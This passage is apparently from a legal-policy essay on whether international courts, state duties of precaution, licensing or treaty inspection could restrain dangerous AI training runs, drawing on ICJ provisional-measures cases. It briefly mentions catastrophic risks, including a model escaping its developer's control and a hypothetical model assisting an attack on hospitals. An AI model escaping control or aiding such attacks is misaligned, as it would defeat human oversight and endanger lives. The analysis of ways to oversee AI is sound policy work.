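| *Nuclear Tests* (1973), Australia v. France | No more tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific | 44 | France should avoid tests that put fallout on Australia | France resumed testing within weeks |
| *LaGrand* (1999), Germany v. United States | A stay of execution | 1 | Granted | Arizona executed the prisoner the same day |
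| *MOX Plant* (2001), Ireland v. Britain, at the law of the sea tribunal | No start for a nuclear fuel plant | 24 | No suspension; both states must consult and share information | The plant started |
| *Pulp Mills* (2006), Argentina v. Uruguay | A halt to construction | 70 | Refused | The mill opened in 2007 |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) | Protection of the Rohingya and of evidence | 73 | Granted in large part | The Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence |
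| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | A halt to the invasion | 18 | Granted | Russia continued |

These orders came much faster than judgments do, but the states that received the most urgent ones mostly disregarded them. The Soviet Union and the United States had already stopped testing in the atmosphere when Australia sued France. The order did not stop France's next tests, though the case may have added to the political pressure on France, which moved its tests underground after 1974.

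Myanmar's record is harder to judge. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* reported that the ruling was unanimous, so even the judge Myanmar had chosen supported it. The ruling required Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, ensure that its forces committed none, preserve evidence and report regularly to the Court. The Gambia had also asked for UN investigators to have access to the country, but the judges did not order it.

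The Court ruled on Myanmar's compliance in the 2026 judgment, nearly seven years later. The breach that the IIMM reports concerns evidence. It is hard to say whether the rest of the order restrained anybody, because the army that had attacked the Rohingya took over the whole government in February 2021, and most of the Rohingya had fled before The Gambia sued.

### What an order to stop a training run would require

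Suppose B had a treaty under which it could sue A, and learned that a company in A was about to train a model that B considered dangerous. B would have to raise the matter with A before suing, because the Court hears only disputes that already exist when a case is filed. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note one month before suing. Myanmar objected that a month was too short to expect a reply, but the judges let the case proceed.

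B would probably find irreparable harm easier to establish than imminence, since mass deaths are plainly irreparable. The Court treats a case as urgent if the harm could occur at any moment before its final decision. That decision may be seven years away, which would help B. But A could cite *Pulp Mills*, where Argentina lost its request partly because the mill would not start operating for another year, so building it posed no imminent threat of pollution. A would argue that training is like building the mill and that any danger begins with the release.

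To answer that, B would need evidence that the model was dangerous before its release, perhaps because thieves could steal the weights or because the company planned to let it act on real systems internally. The company would hold nearly all of this evidence.

B would also have little time to get an order before a training run ended. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company using 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that figure in about 29 days. Even if B applied on the first day, an order that took 73 days, as in the Myanmar case, would come about six weeks after the run ended. Larger models take longer to train, but B would need time to discover the run and prepare its case.

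The order would have to specify which computers must stop and for how long. It would bind A, not the company, so A's officials would need a domestic law allowing them to halt private computing. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling on ICJ judgments suggests that an ICJ order would not give them that power. Somebody would then have to check that the run had stopped. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but a data centre's electricity use shows that its computers are busy without showing what they are doing.

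Judges might well hesitate to halt a company's main project until a judgment in the 2030s, especially if its foreign competitors could carry on. An order like the one in *MOX Plant* looks more realistic. The tribunal refused to stop the plant but made Britain and Ireland exchange information about the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution. In an AI case, a court could order A to have the model tested before release, share a summary with B and preserve the records. Even that order might not be safe to rely on, since Myanmar failed to preserve records.

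### Arguments that states must already regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. It starts from precaution, the idea that a state may have to act before the science is certain. The paper regards precaution as a general principle of international law that began in environmental law and now covers any existential risk to humanity.

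Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that this duty, read together with precaution, requires states to regulate AI before anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. But they think the possible harm is large enough that the duty applies despite this uncertainty.

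They also argue that existing laws deal with narrower problems, such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, and don't address extinction. SB 53 has since narrowed that gap by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. But publishing an assessment is a modest obligation for a harm as large as extinction.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed because technology leaders themselves have warned about it. These warnings could also be evidence of what the home state knew, though they are much less specific than a test result for a particular model.

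### Objections to a present duty

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on precaution having a more settled legal status than it has. In the 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the judges saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet fully part of that law. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ thought a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the river treaty but did not accept that it reversed the burden of proof, so B would still have to prove that A had done too little.

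Scientific disagreement makes it harder to judge a state's conduct before a harm than after it. After the attack on the hospitals, nobody could deny that the model was capable of helping with such an attack. Before it, each side would call experts, and the judges would have to decide whose forecast to believe. They could do this reasonably well if testers had watched the model break into a copy of a hospital network, but it would be much harder with extinction, because there is no record to examine. The case for a present duty is therefore strongest for dangers that somebody has already demonstrated, though the argument from precaution is mainly about undemonstrated ones.

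A duty to regulate is also vague. The best-known statement of precaution, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures", but doesn't specify which measures qualify. State A could point to its disclosure laws as evidence that it does regulate. It could also argue that slowing AI carries its own risks, such as delaying new medicines, and that precaution gives a government no basis for choosing between risks.

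A state would need the other state's consent to sue it, however early the breach. An early breach could still make it easier to find a willing claimant. If only injured states could sue, no state could bring a claim before harm occurred, but the ICJ's 2022 judgment in *Application of the Genocide Convention* removed that obstacle for duties owed to every party to a treaty.

Governments have another reason to resist the argument. If careless supervision is a breach in itself, a state that considers American or Chinese rules too weak could take countermeasures now, before any accident. Some would do so out of real concern, but others might use AI safety as a pretext for restricting trade.

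### Licensing and inspection

Governments can also prevent harm without accusing anyone of a breach. Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model until a regulator approves it. Inspectors then check whether the company follows the rules.

| Method | What starts it | Who has to prove what | What A must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim over careless supervision | B files a case | B must prove that A fell short | The court's jurisdiction |
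| Provisional measures | B files a case and an urgent request | B must show an imminent, irreparable risk | Apparent jurisdiction |
| Licensing by A | The company applies | The company must show that it meets the conditions | Its own legislation |
| Inspection under a treaty | A schedule, a random choice or another state's request | The company must open its site and records | The treaty |

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model. If the evidence is unclear, the regulator can refuse the licence or ask for more tests, whereas a court will normally rule against B. Licence conditions can also be specific, such as a requirement to keep the model's weights in a secure facility, and the regulator could change them within months if the threat changed.

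Due diligence and licensing are compatible, because the Commission's prevention articles treat prior authorisation as part of what a careful state does. B could therefore cite the lack of a licensing system as a breach.

Licensing has weaknesses that lawsuits don't. A's regulator answers to A's voters and may give little weight to deaths in B. It may also depend on the company for expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Neither country brought a claim against the United States. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States did so two days after China. Other countries could act that fast because they controlled their own airspace, but they have no similar control over an AI model whose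 weights anyone can download.

International inspection would give B some protection against a lenient regulator in A. It would need A's consent too, but a government may find it easier to accept routine visits that apply to everyone than to agree to be a defendant. The United States and China have both accepted such visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which sends international inspectors to commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. Any party can also demand a visit to a suspicious site at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. No state used that power in the convention's first 25 years.
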